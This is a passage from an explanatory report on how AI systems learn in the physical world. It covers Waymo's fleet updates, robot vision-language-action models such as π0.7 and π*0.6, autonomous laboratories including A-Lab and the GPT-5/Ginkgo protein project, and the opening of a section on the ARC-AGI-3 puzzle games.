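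People also decide where the cars may drive. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that Waymo operates in 15 cities and prepares for new ones with trials on closed courses, then phased testing on public roads. It also maps the streets in detail before carrying passengers. Freeway driving was more restricted. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists only five areas where the company had allowed it.

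### Why one car does not learn on its own

Waymo's cars do not update their own driving networks during a ride. If they did, they would be carrying passengers with untested software. Instead, the Critic searches recordings from the whole fleet for poor driving, and Waymo generates better alternatives as training data. Waymo then tests the new network in simulation and installs it only after a safety review.

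A single car would also learn slowly, because it rarely meets the situations that matter most. There were 11 closed-lane incidents in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If all 4,488 cars had been equally likely to be involved, each would have had an incident about every 45 years. Many of the cars never used freeways, so the interval is shorter for those that did, but still far too long for a car to learn from its own mistakes.

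Cars that run the same software also share its faults. If one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly, but three Waymos entered the same construction zone on the same day.

A software fix sent to every car can fail in all of them. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, concerns cars that stopped for school buses but set off again while the buses' red lights were still flashing. By December 2025, every affected car had received the new software. In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked, because most of the violations it knew of had happened after the update.

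## Robots that handle objects in homes and factories

A driverless car tries not to touch other objects, but a robot that folds laundry or packs boxes has to handle them. Cloth and cardboard bend in ways that are hard to predict. Traditional factory robots avoid the problem by repeating fixed movements on parts that always arrive in the same place, which doesn't work in an unfamiliar kitchen.

The main current approach is the vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) traces the term to RT-2, a 2023 model that wrote out robot movements as text. Developers start with a network already trained on images and text from the web, so it can recognise a mug or a sponge, and then train it on recordings of robots at work. In most of these recordings, a person steers the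 robot's arms remotely, which is called teleoperation.

### From camera image to motor command

In April 2026 the American company Physical Intelligence released π0.7, a model that controls several kinds of one-armed and two-armed robot. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe how it turns a request such as "clean the kitchen" into movement:

- A high-level policy names the next subtask, such as "open the fridge door".
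- A separate image generator draws what the robot's cameras should show a few seconds later.
- A vision-language network with 4 billion parameters processes these pictures together with the subtask, the current camera images and the positions of the robot's joints.
- A smaller network, the action expert, uses the result to produce a chunk of 50 movement commands.
- A simple controller drives the joints to the commanded positions.

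Most of the robots take 50 commands a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. The robot carries out only the first 15 or 25 commands before switching to a newer chunk, so it can correct itself two or three times a second. Computing a chunk takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on a data-centre processor, while the robot keeps moving. Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 240 milliseconds during training so that each new chunk would join smoothly onto the old one.

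The action expert has to cope with the fact that there is often more than one good way to move. Suppose a cup stands between the gripper and a sponge, and people in the recordings went round it on the left half the time and on the right the other half. A network trained to minimise its average error would steer straight into the cup. π0.7 uses a method called flow matching instead. In training, it mixes a recorded movement *a* with random noise ε,

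x = (1 − τ) a + τ ε

where τ is between 0 and 1, and the network learns to predict the difference ε − a from the mixture. To produce a movement, the action expert starts from pure noise and removes the predicted difference in small steps.

For example, suppose the correct angle for one joint is 10 degrees and the random starting value is −20. A perfect prediction of the difference, the starting value minus the correct angle, is −30. Subtracting a fifth of that at each of five steps takes the angle from −20 to −14, −8, −2, 4 and 10. π0.7 also takes five steps, but it adjusts every joint in all 50 commands at once. Different starting noise can lead to the path on the left or the path on the right, and rarely to one in between.

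### Subgoal images

A picture of the gripper already on the fridge door's handle shows where to grip it, a detail missing from the instruction "open the fridge door". The image generator that supplies such pictures has 14 billion parameters, nearly three times as many as π0.7, and its developers trained it on robot data and on videos and edited images from the web. It generates new subgoal images whenever the subtask changes or four seconds have passed. Generating them takes 1.25 seconds on four processors.

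Subgoal images matter most when an instruction goes against the patterns in the training recordings. In those recordings, robots moved food from the fridge to the microwave but never from the microwave to the fridge. When Ai and colleagues asked for food to be moved to the fridge instead, the subgoal images were critical for success.

The image generator is a learned model of the environment, but it does much less planning than MuZero, which compares many possible futures before each move. It generates an image of one desirable future, and no other part of the system checks whether the robot can reach that future or whether a different one would be better.

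π0.7 also takes in labels that describe how well a task is to be done. For each training recording, these gave the speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. In use, the labels are always set to the highest quality, no mistakes and a fast time. This lets the developers train on clumsy and failed attempts without teaching the robot to imitate them. They tested the idea by training eight laundry-folding models on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings or on all of them, with and without labels. Without labels, adding poorer recordings could make the robot worse. With labels, performance kept rising.

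### Unseen kitchens and an unfamiliar robot

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. Each of the 14 scenarios had three to six instructions, such as to tidy items or wipe up a spill. π0.7 followed far more instructions correctly than the company's two previous models.

One test used the UR5e, a heavy industrial arm. The company had recorded shirt folding on small, light robots but no laundry folding on a pair of UR5e arms. With subgoal images, π0.7 folded shirts on the UR5e pair in 80% of attempts. On the light robots, people usually tilted the gripper to press the cloth against the table, but on the larger arms π0.7 grasped it from straight above.

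For comparison, ten experienced teleoperators tried the same task on the UR5e pair for the first time and succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. They were working through an awkward, unfamiliar machine, so the result doesn't show that π0.7 folds shirts as well as a person. They also made only 30 attempts in total, which gives their success rate a margin of error of about ±14 percentage points. The test shows that a skill can transfer between very different robots, which is useful because recording people operating industrial arms is slow and expensive.

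Across the experiments, success rates were often above 90% on tasks in the training data, and between 60% and 80% on new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. Ai and colleagues admit that "new" is hard to define, because their dataset is so large that a similar movement may appear in it under another name.

π0.7 needed a person's help with longer unfamiliar tasks. It could not cook a sweet potato in an air fryer when simply told to, but it could load the air fryer when someone talked it through the steps, such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". After the developers trained the high-level policy on these spoken instructions, the robot did about as well without the coach, though the plan for the task still came from that person.

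### How π\*0.6 learned from its own attempts

A robot that only imitates recordings is unlikely to become faster than the people it copies, and its small errors compound, as the Blanco telescope's did. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, November 2025) describes how Physical Intelligence trained an earlier model on its own successes and failures.

The robot gets a reward of −1 for every time step and a large extra penalty if a person judges that the attempt failed. A second, smaller network learns a value function from these rewards. When an attempt is going well, the value is roughly minus the number of steps still needed.

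The advantage of a stretch of movement is a measure of how much better it went than predicted:

advantage = rewards during the stretch + value after − value before

Suppose the value network predicts that folding a shirt will take 400 more steps, so the value is −400. Fifty steps later, the robot has a good hold on the collar, and the network predicts 330 more. The advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, because the robot is 20 steps ahead of the original prediction. If the shirt had slipped and the prediction had risen to 420, the advantage would have been −50 − 420 + 400 = −70.

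The training program labels each stretch of movement "positive" or "negative", depending on whether its advantage is above a threshold for the task. The robot's policy then learns to predict the movement from the camera images, the instruction and this label. While the robot is working, the label is set to "positive", so the policy produces the kind of movement that went better than predicted. The policy also learns from poor attempts, which some other methods discard.

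People also watched some of the attempts and took over by remote control when the robot was about to fail. The program automatically labelled these corrections "positive". They helped teach the robot to recover from large mistakes but could not teach it speed, because an operator who takes over halfway through a task rarely moves smoothly.

On the two hardest tasks, making espresso and folding varied laundry, this practice more than doubled successful completions per hour and roughly halved the failure rate. Success rates reached 90% or more on every task except folding varied laundry, for which Amin and colleagues measured success on button-up shirts.

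The amount of practice was modest. For T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of 300 attempts without human corrections raised the number folded per hour by 50%. For cardboard boxes, each round had 600 unaided attempts and 360 with human corrections. The number of boxes assembled per hour fell after the first round and doubled only after the second. In another test, the robot at first often folded a T-shirt with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time.

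People still judged every attempt, reset the scene and supplied the corrections. The robot explored very little, trying new movements only through the randomness in its policy or when a person intervened. That is enough to improve at a task it can nearly do, but probably not to work out how to do a very different one. The weights changed only between rounds, when engineers retrained the model on the latest batch of data. Waymo improves its cars in a similar way, but more slowly.

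Another model, π0.7, later trained on recordings of π\*0.6 at work and matched its performance on the same tasks without any further training on those tasks.

### Remembering which steps are done

A robot told to add two spoonfuls of sugar may see the same image after the first spoonful as before it, so the current image alone does not determine what to do next. This breaks the Markov assumption behind most planning methods. Early vision-language-action models often had no memory, and processing every past image is too slow when the robot needs a new chunk of actions several times a second.

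Torne, Pertsch and colleagues (2026), in *MEM*, gave Physical Intelligence's robots two kinds of memory. The long-term memory is a short text that the high-level policy rewrites each time it chooses a subtask. For instance, after the robot picks up a bowl, the policy adds this to "I placed a plate in the cabinet and moved to the counter". It can later compress the details, replacing descriptions of a light green bowl, a dark blue bowl and a bright yellow bowl with "three bowls". To create training examples, the researchers gave a language model lists of subtasks, marked as successes or failures, and had it summarise the information that was still relevant.

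The short-term memory covers recent video, which the robot needs when its own arm hides an object or when it has just missed a grasp. To reduce computation, the system compares the patches within each image, then compares each patch with the one in the same position at other times. For six images of 1,000 patches each, this takes about 6 million comparisons, while comparing every patch with every other patch across all six images would take 36 million. Training began with six images a second apart and was later extended to as many as 18 images covering 54 seconds.

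With both memories, the robots could do tasks lasting up to 15 minutes, such as cleaning a kitchen or making a grilled cheese sandwich. They could also change their grip after a failed attempt. *Explicit Language Memory for Long-Horizon Planning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tested a similar text memory in simulation and on real robots, and it too reduced the number of skipped steps.

### Improving without new weights

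Memory can also help robots learn during use. Shi, Tang and colleagues (2026) write in *VLRLA* that retraining a robot on the spot takes tens of minutes to hours and considerable human effort. They instead added a memory of past attempts and rewards to π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model, and kept the weights fixed while the robot worked.

The training data had to include series of attempts that got better over time. For one real robot, the researchers recorded the model's unaided attempts, then attempts in which a person corrected the first third, then the first two-thirds, and finally the whole movement. They ordered these from worst to best so that the network learned to produce better movements as its record of experience grew.

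They first tested the method on 12 simulated tasks and compared it with reinforcement learning that does change the weights.

| Average success rate | π0.5 | With reinforcement learning | With memory of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks used in training | 48.6% | 59.2% | 66.2% |
| Six new tasks | 53.3% | 60.8% | 60.6% |

The gains were less certain on a real robot, which had to put an apple, a starfruit or a grape into a bowl or onto a plate. π0.5 succeeded in 21 of 45 runs. The new version succeeded in 19 on its first attempt, when its memory was empty, and in 28 on its fourth. The trend is promising, but with so few runs, the seven extra successes over π0.5 could be due to chance.

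A second test examined the use of feedback separately. The robot was told to put a power adapter "into the plate", but there were two plates, one green and one yellow, and only choosing the correct one earned a reward. The success rate rose after the first attempt, when the robot had its first reward to learn from. The robot therefore learned during use, but it did not need to explore deliberately, because trying either plate reveals which one is right. It also still depended on an external reward to determine whether it had succeeded.

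*Retrieve, Don't Retrain* (2026) describes a way for robots to do new tasks without retraining. The program looks up a recorded demonstration that matches the robot's current situation, and a neural network outputs only the adjustments that the robot's body requires. The method works only if someone has already recorded a suitable demonstration.

### Models released since the summer of 2026

Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 on 30 July 2026. Humanoid robots commonly use one model to plan a task and a vision-language-action model to convert the plan into movements, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. Google says the new series can handle chores with hundreds of steps. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) describes the planning model, which interprets video and can coordinate several robots.

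The new action model's main advance is that it can control a humanoid's whole body, from its feet to its fingertips, while most earlier models moved only arms and grippers. The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room* reports that the system adapts to a new robot in a few hours but, according to DeepMind's own figures, is still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. Salivio (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 for humanoids* that developers can use the planning model through Google's AI Studio, while the action model and a version that runs on the robot are limited to early-access partners.

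In October 2026 Physical Intelligence began offering its latest models to outside developers as a test service. Customers upload recordings from their own robots, use them to adapt a model, and run it over the internet. This suggests that the models still usually need some data from the customer's own robot and task.

Robbyant, which publishes its models openly, has concentrated on learning from many types of robot. *From Foundation to Application* (Wu, Wang et al., 2026) describes LingBot-VLA 2.0, which Robbyant trained on data from 20 types, from single arms to humanoids with fingers. To combine this data, the developers represent every robot's position and movement as a list of 55 numbers. Each body part has its own places in the list, and the places for a waist or a movable head are left unused if the robot doesn't have one.

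### Scores that collapse when the cup moves

Developers ran most of these tests themselves, on their own robots and tasks, so the results are hard to compare. The most widely used shared test is LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. Several models now score around 98% on it, including some that were never trained on a large collection of robot data.

Such scores can be misleading. Kadam and Parsa describe a follow-up test in which researchers moved the objects slightly from their usual positions. Two models that had scored above 90% fell to zero, and π0.5 still scored 38% on one group of tasks. In another test, changing the camera's viewpoint or the arm's starting position cut success rates from about 95% to below 30%, and many models largely ignored the instruction. The models had apparently memorised movements that worked in the original scenes.

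*RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and Lee, 2025) compared models without using fixed scenes. Evaluators at seven universities and institutes, all using the same type of robot, invented their own tasks. They ran two models on each task without knowing which was which, and judged which did better. More than 600 comparisons of seven models produced a more accurate ranking than a conventional test at a single site.

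This is the best design for independent evaluation so far, because a developer can't tune a model to tasks that an evaluator hasn't invented yet. But its main result is a ranking, and the best of the seven models may still be too unreliable to use. The published comparison is from June 2025 and predates π0.7 and Gemini Robotics 2.

### From a demonstration to a job

Amin and colleagues report three longer runs of π\*0.6. It made espresso drinks for 13 hours straight, folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours without interruption, and assembled boxes that a factory used for packaging. The box assembly is the closest to paid work because the factory needed the boxes. Physical Intelligence said in February 2026 that partner companies were using its models to solve real problems.

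These runs are good evidence that a robot can keep working for long periods, but they are weak evidence of how reliably it works. The success rates come from separate timed trials, which counted a box as a success if the robot finished it within ten minutes. These rates don't show how many boxes the factory rejected or how often a person stepped in. Waymo's record is far more informative because it covers every mile its taxis drive and every reported injury.

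Whether a success rate of 90% is good enough depends on the consequences of failure. Suppose a robot attempts 20 boxes an hour and a worker needs two minutes to deal with each failure. At 90%, the robot fails twice an hour and takes up four minutes of the worker's time, so one person could look after at most 15 robots. At 99%, the limit would be 150. Dropping a box does little harm, but a robot whose failures spill boiling water or break a customer's machine might need a much higher success rate before anyone could leave it unattended.

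Homes are harder because chores take many steps. A robot that has a 90% chance of completing each of ten steps, and can't recover from a failure, will finish the chore only 35% of the time. At 99% per step it would finish 90% of the time, and at 70%, the middle of π0.7's range for new tasks, less than 3% of the time. Memory and the ability to retry therefore matter as much as skill at any single step.

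Remote operators could fill the gap. Waymo's remote workers only provide information, but the operators in Physical Intelligence's training runs took control of the robots' arms. A robot that often needs this help is partly a way for people to do manual work remotely, so interventions per hour would be one of the most useful figures a company could publish.

### Is there enough robot data?

Language models improved largely because the web already held an enormous amount of text. Nobody had recorded robot movements on that scale, and Kadam and Parsa note that robot learning has historically used datasets several orders of magnitude smaller.

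Recent language models train on roughly 10 trillion words, which would take a person reading 250 words a minute about 670 million hours, or 76,000 years, to read. LingBot-VLA 2.0 used 50,000 hours of robot recordings, or less than six years. By this measure, the text is over 13,000 times as large. The comparison is crude, because an hour of video from several cameras contains far more raw data than an hour of reading, though much of that data is repetitive.

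More robot data helps. Kadam and Parsa report that the first LingBot-VLA improved steadily as its training data grew from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. But collecting this kind of data requires robots, operators and careful checking. For the second version, Wu and colleagues started with about 90,000 hours and discarded 40,000 because of jerky movements, idle robots, blurred video and other faults.

Some developers train robot models partly on videos of people. LingBot-VLA 2.0 used 10,000 hours of first-person video, and version N1.7 of NVIDIA's GR00T used 20,000. Software estimates the position of the hands in each frame, and the model learns to predict how they will move. Video doesn't record the force of a grip or the commands a robot's motors would need, so developers still combine it with robot data.

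Video can also teach a model how objects behave. DreamZero, a 14-billion-parameter model, began as a video generator and learned to predict future images and robot movements together. It trained on only about 500 hours of varied robot data, yet in its developers' tests it made more than twice as much progress on unfamiliar tasks as leading vision-language-action models. If other groups can repeat that result, the shortage of robot data may be less serious than the number of hours suggests.

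Web images and text seem to help robots less than data from other robots and other places. In tests of π0.5, data from other robots and places was important for success in unfamiliar homes. Web data mainly helped the robot deal with objects missing from the robot recordings, and its effect on overall success was not statistically significant.

Simulation is cheaper than real practice and can run many robots in parallel. Qwen-VLA, a model that both handles objects and navigates, was developed using 7.2 million simulated recordings. Simulators are less reliable for cloth, liquids and other things that change shape, which include much of what people want household robots to handle. Video generators are a partial alternative. In one project, a humanoid robot learned 22 new behaviours from generated videos, although its operators had recorded only one task.

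The remaining option is for robots to collect data while they work, as they did for π\*0.6. A thousand robots working ten hours a day would match LingBot-VLA 2.0's robot data in five days. They would need about 180 years to reach 670 million hours, while a million robots would need a little over two months. But people will buy a million robots only if the robots are already useful. Until then, most of the data has to come from paid operators and small fleets.

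Robots also learn less from hours spent repeating one job than from hours of varied work. When Ai and colleagues removed the most varied fifth of π0.7's training data, the robot did much worse on new tasks than when they removed a random fifth. A household robot would therefore learn little of what it needs from a large fleet that only folded boxes.

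## Laboratories that choose and run their own experiments

Household robots explore very little, but in an automated laboratory, exploration is the purpose. A failed reaction usually wastes only a little material, and its result still helps decide what to try next. The laboratory repeats five steps:

- Propose: software picks the ingredients and conditions for an experiment.
- Run: robots mix the samples and heat or incubate them.
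- Measure: instruments record the result, such as how much product formed.
- Update: the software revises its model of how the conditions affect the result.
- Choose: the software uses the revised model to pick the next experiment.

These laboratories usually plan only one experiment or batch ahead, far fewer steps than a chess engine. Their main difficulty is that their model of the environment starts out poor, and each improvement to it requires time and materials.

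### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is a standard method for choosing the next experiment when each one takes a lot of time or money. It uses a statistical model that gives a predicted result μ(x) for any set of conditions *x*, along with a standard deviation σ(x) that measures how uncertain the prediction is. The usual model, a Gaussian process, assumes that similar conditions give similar results, so its uncertainty is small near past experiments and large far from them.

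One common rule picks the experiment with the highest

score(x) = μ(x) + κ σ(x)

where κ is a number that people set to control how much the laboratory explores. Suppose a chemist wants the highest yield from a reaction, three temperatures are possible and κ is 2.

| Temperature | Predicted yield | Uncertainty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 °C | 70% | 2 | 74 |
| 70 °C | 66% | 3 | 72 |
| 90 °C | 58% | 10 | 78 |

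The laboratory tries 90 °C, the temperature with the lowest predicted yield, because the true yield there could easily be above 70%. If κ were below 1.5, the laboratory would choose 60 °C and might never measure the yield at 90 °C.

The next choice depends on the result. Suppose each measurement has an error of about 5 percentage points, half the uncertainty of the prediction for 90 °C. The model weights each number by one over the square of its uncertainty, so the measurement counts four times as much as the prediction. A measured yield of 78% would raise the estimate to 0.2 × 58 + 0.8 × 78 = 74% and cut the uncertainty to about 4.5 points. The score would then be 83, so the laboratory would test 90 °C again. A measured yield of 48% would lower the estimate to 50% and the score to 59, so the laboratory would test 60 °C next. For simplicity, this example treats the three temperatures as unrelated,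 but a Gaussian process would also adjust its prediction for 70 °C.

The bonus for uncertainty resembles the one in AlphaZero's search formula, but running the experiment at 90 °C is exploration in the real world, like the delivery robot's trip down the unfamiliar corridor.

### Adam and A-Lab

In 2009, Ross King and colleagues reported in *Science* that Adam, a robot at Aberystwyth University in Wales, had formed and tested its own hypotheses about yeast. Some yeast enzymes had no known gene, and Adam looked for the genes that encode them. It grew strains that each lacked one gene and measured how added nutrients affected their growth. If a missing gene normally helps yeast make a nutrient, supplying that nutrient should restore growth. The team then confirmed Adam's conclusions with manual experiments.

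A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, makes inorganic powders. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes its first run. People gave it a list of 58 compounds that calculations had predicted to be stable. Software proposed a recipe for each, robots mixed and heated the ingredients, and more software identified the product. If the recipe produced too little of the target compound, A-Lab tried another.

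According to Chemistry World, A-Lab ran for 17 days and did 21 experiments a day. The team reported that the lab had made 41 new compounds, a success rate of 71%.

### The dispute over A-Lab's compounds

A-Lab identified its products by X-ray diffraction, in which a powder scatters X-rays into a pattern of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Two metals might occupy alternate positions in an ordered compound but share the same positions at random in a disordered one. Their diffraction patterns may differ only in a few weak peaks, so software searching for the ordered compound can mistake the disordered one for it.

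*Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argued that this had happened on a large scale. It concluded that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that chemists already knew, and that A-Lab had discovered no new materials.

The A-Lab team (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues) later published an *Author Correction* in *Nature*. They explained that "new" meant new to the prediction software, not necessarily new to science, and removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data. They also re-analysed the diffraction patterns of the other 40 compounds by hand, confirmed the software's conclusion for 36 and found four inconclusive. That leaves 36 of the original 58 targets (62%) confirmed.

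In the correction, the A-Lab team largely concedes the point about novelty but not the one about identification. Reviewers checked the new analysis, so it is stronger evidence than the software's original identifications. But it used the same kind of data, and X-ray diffraction alone often can't show whether a compound is ordered. A-Lab can clearly make many compounds from a list without help, but its first run is poor evidence that it can discover materials.

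The dispute matters for every laboratory that evaluates its own results, because a wrong evaluation affects what it does next. If A-Lab wrongly recorded a success, it would stop looking for a better recipe. A fast laboratory also collects many false successes even if its test is fairly accurate. If 100 of its 2,000 experiments succeed and its test is right 95% of the time, it will accept 95 of the real successes and 95 of the 1,900 failures, so half of its reported successes will be false.

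A second test that is equally accurate but makes different mistakes would cut the false successes to about five and keep about 90 of the real ones. Rerunning the same software on the same pattern would remove no false successes, because it would make the same mistakes, so Adam's team was wise to repeat the work by hand. A-Lab's evaluation has since become more automated. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that an AI agent now interprets the laboratory's results and proposes the next round.

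### GPT-5 designs protein mixtures

In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company in Boston, published the results of a project in which the language model GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots. The aim was to lower the cost of making a protein by cell-free protein synthesis, which uses the machinery of bacterial cells without the living cells. Scientists break the cells open and mix the contents, called the lysate, with DNA that encodes the protein and with salts, sugars and other ingredients. The ingredients affect one another, so a good mixture is hard to find by intuition.

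*Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, by Smith, Wong and colleagues, describes a loop in which GPT-5 designed experiments for plastic plates with 384 small wells. Each plate held 78 mixtures, with four copies of each, plus controls. A validation program rejected designs that the robots could not carry out. The robots then filled the plates and usually incubated them for 20 hours. The protein glows green, so an instrument measured the brightness of each well to determine how much protein had formed. Software returned the results to GPT-5, which analysed them, wrote notes and designed the next plates.

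The project had six rounds.

| Round | Plates | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 146 | GPT-5 started without examples or results |
| 2 | 32 | Results from the first round |
| 3 | 64 | Some of the extra ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested |
| 4 | 48 | Internet access, analysis tools, more detailed data, a paper on the best earlier recipe, and better DNA and lysate |
| 5 | 62 | Results from the fourth round |
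| 6 | 128 | Ranking of designs by criteria that experts had written |

The 480 plates tested 29,527 different mixtures in six months. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) reports larger totals of more than 36,000 mixtures on 580 plates, which seem to include tests outside the six rounds.

The best mixture made the protein for $422 per gram, 40% less than the earlier record of $698 from Michael Jewett's laboratory at Stanford University. It also produced 27% more protein per litre, 3.04 grams compared with 2.39.

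### How much of the gain came from GPT-5

The earlier mixture cost $1,676 per litre. The new one cost about $1,283 per litre, based on $422 per gram and 3.04 grams per litre. The cheaper mixture and the higher output therefore contributed about equally to the 40% saving.

Most of the $393 saving per litre came from staff fixing the amounts of lysate and DNA, the two most expensive components, below those in the earlier recipe. The other ingredients, which GPT-5 chose, account for only about $65. GPT-5 probably contributed more by finding mixtures that produced more protein from less lysate and DNA. But Ginkgo's staff also improved the quality of the lysate and DNA after the third round, and Smith, Wong and colleagues did not measure this effect separately from that of the mixtures.

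Cost and output both improved sharply in the fourth round. By then GPT-5 had new tools, more data and the paper on the earlier recipe, so it is unclear which change mattered most. There is some evidence that the model's knowledge of chemistry helped. Before it had the paper, it suggested several ingredients critical to the earlier recipe's low cost, including ribose and potassium phosphate.

Chance is less of a concern because staff retested the leading mixtures. In the first round, after staff had improved some of the stock solutions, copies of the same mixture on a typical plate varied by about 17%, so an average of four copies has an error of about 8.5%. With that error, the luckiest of 1,000 equally good mixtures would look more than 25% better than average.

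The comparison with the earlier record is weaker. Smith, Wong and colleagues took the figures for the earlier recipe from Jewett's laboratory and did not report making it with their own materials, so part of the gap could reflect differences between the two laboratories. They also did not compare GPT-5 with another way of choosing experiments, such as Bayesian optimisation, which might have done as well or much worse with nearly 30,000 mixtures.

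The robots also measured a proxy for the result people wanted, because they tested mixtures in plates, while the record costs come from 2-millilitre tubes that staff handled manually. Mixtures produce far more protein in the tubes because they get more oxygen there. Of the six best mixtures in the final comparison, the cheapest in tubes produced the least protein in the plates. A mixture that cost $430 per gram in tubes produced about two and a half times as much in the plates, so it may be more useful to other automated laboratories.

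The recipe may not work equally well for other proteins. The team tried one of the best mixtures on 12 others. It produced enough of six to detect with a standard laboratory method, and a more sensitive test detected nine.

### Negative water and other mistakes

Only two of the 480 plates had serious design errors. In one, GPT-5 specified a larger volume of ingredients than the wells were meant to hold. Joy Jiao of OpenAI told Scientific American (*AI-designed experiments run by robots hint at a new approach to biology*) that the model had "set the amount of water to something negative". Staff ran the plate anyway, with a slightly larger total volume, and changed the validation program to prevent the error. In the other plate, a unit conversion error left only sugars in the wells, so no protein formed.

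This error rate applies to designs that had already passed validation. The team had GPT-5 produce twice as many designs as needed because some would fail. This made the validation program important, much like the program that checks a Waymo car's proposed paths. It could rule out plates that were physically impossible, but not those that weren't worth running.

In the first three rounds, the team also had another language model, acting as a senior scientist, score each design before it was run. The best mixtures came from designs with both high and low scores, and costs also fell in rounds without scoring. Running the experiment was still the only reliable way to find out whether a mixture worked.

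### What Ginkgo's staff did

Smith, Wong and colleagues describe human intervention as largely limited to preparing, loading and unloading materials. That is a fair account of a normal day's experiments, but staff did much more over the whole project:

- They wrote every procedure that the robots followed. GPT-5 chose only what went into the wells.
- They diluted or reformulated ingredients that the robots had been dispensing inaccurately.
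- They bought the new ingredients that GPT-5 had suggested, if suppliers sold them.
- They prepared better DNA and lysate.
- They tested the leading mixtures in tubes.

GPT-5 took about an hour to analyse the data and propose new experiments, according to Scientific American. Most of the six months was therefore spent on physical work, including process improvements that the model could not make itself.

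GPT-5 apparently improved by reading earlier results, since Smith, Wong and colleagues describe no retraining between rounds. This is learning during use, but people had to store the results and supply them again. Staff also decided to run four copies of each mixture, which fixed in advance how much effort was divided between checking results and trying new mixtures. This may have helped, because *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) finds that language-model agents misallocate measurements when results are noisy.

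### Agents that write the procedure

AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, gives more of this work to software. Its developers published their results in *Nature* on 4 November 2026. According to the Chinese news report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026), separate AI agents search the literature, select reagents, design the procedure, write the code, run the equipment and analyse the results. Each instrument comes with a plain-language description and a standard set of commands, so the agents can combine instruments in new ways.

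In its longest demonstration, AutoDNA stored digital data in DNA and read it back without error after 11,382 hardware operations. This is mainly evidence of good execution, since the task involved little exploration. If each operation had a one-in-10,000 chance of an unrecoverable failure, a run of that length would succeed only 32% of the time. The result was also easy to verify by comparing the recovered data with the original.

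AutoDNA also optimised DNA synthesis, and EconoTimes' *Shanghai Jiao Tong’s AutoDNA Coordinates Work* (2026) reports yields comparable to those experts had achieved. The system finished procedures 3.2 times as fast by running several at once. People built and configured the laboratory, prepared reagents, dealt with a few equipment failures and interpreted some of the results, as Turner (2026) notes in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*.

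VERID, a system Google is testing on a liquid-handling robot, keeps a digital copy of the workbench, including how much liquid each well contains, and checks every command for problems such as a collision before the robot acts. Another Chinese news report, *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026), describes a mistake similar to the one A-Lab's critics alleged. The system identified a molecule as an improvement, but control tests showed that the molecule did not recognise its target. The system then changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Researchers still review its designs and procedures and supervise the robot.

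A language model can also contribute to laboratory work without controlling any equipment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, from November 2026, reports laboratory evidence that proteins designed by the models bound to five targets. OpenAI does not credit the models with carrying out the tests, so people presumably arranged and ran them.

### Who sets the question and the score

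People chose the question in all of these projects. Adam's developers had it study yeast genes, A-Lab received a list of compounds, and OpenAI and Ginkgo decided to reduce the cost of a protein. People also limited which experiments the systems could run. GPT-5, for example, could use only listed ingredients, in volumes the robots could dispense.

However, GPT-5 helped widen that range by proposing more than 20 ingredients that were not on the list. Several ended up in the best mixtures. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation can't do this because it searches only among the options people give it. A language model can draw on published chemistry to suggest new options, although here people still had to approve and buy them.

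People also chose the measure of success, and they chose an unusually convenient one. Jiao told Scientific American that it is hard even to verify whether an experiment is well designed, so the team picked a protein whose glow gives a quick, clear reading. Many biological questions have no such signal. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts mathematics, where checking a candidate solution costs almost nothing, with biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. Agents that do machine-learning research also have an advantage because their experiments run on computers. A laboratory that tests 78 mixtures on a plate overnight can tolerate thousands of poor guesses, but one studying whether a drug slows a disease over several years can tolerate very few.

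## Learning unfamiliar games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 puzzle games that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026 to test AI systems. The player sees a coloured grid and a few controls, and has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. The software in an automated laboratory, by contrast, starts with a list of ingredients it may vary and a measurement to improve.

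According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the designers wanted to test exploration, planning and execution, along with modelling (working out the rules from observations) and goal-setting (working out which situation to aim for).

### A key, a door and no instructions

Every game uses a grid of 64 × 64 cells in 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, click on a cell or undo a move. Nothing changes between turns, so there is no time pressure. The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go", so that knowledge of language or culture would not help.

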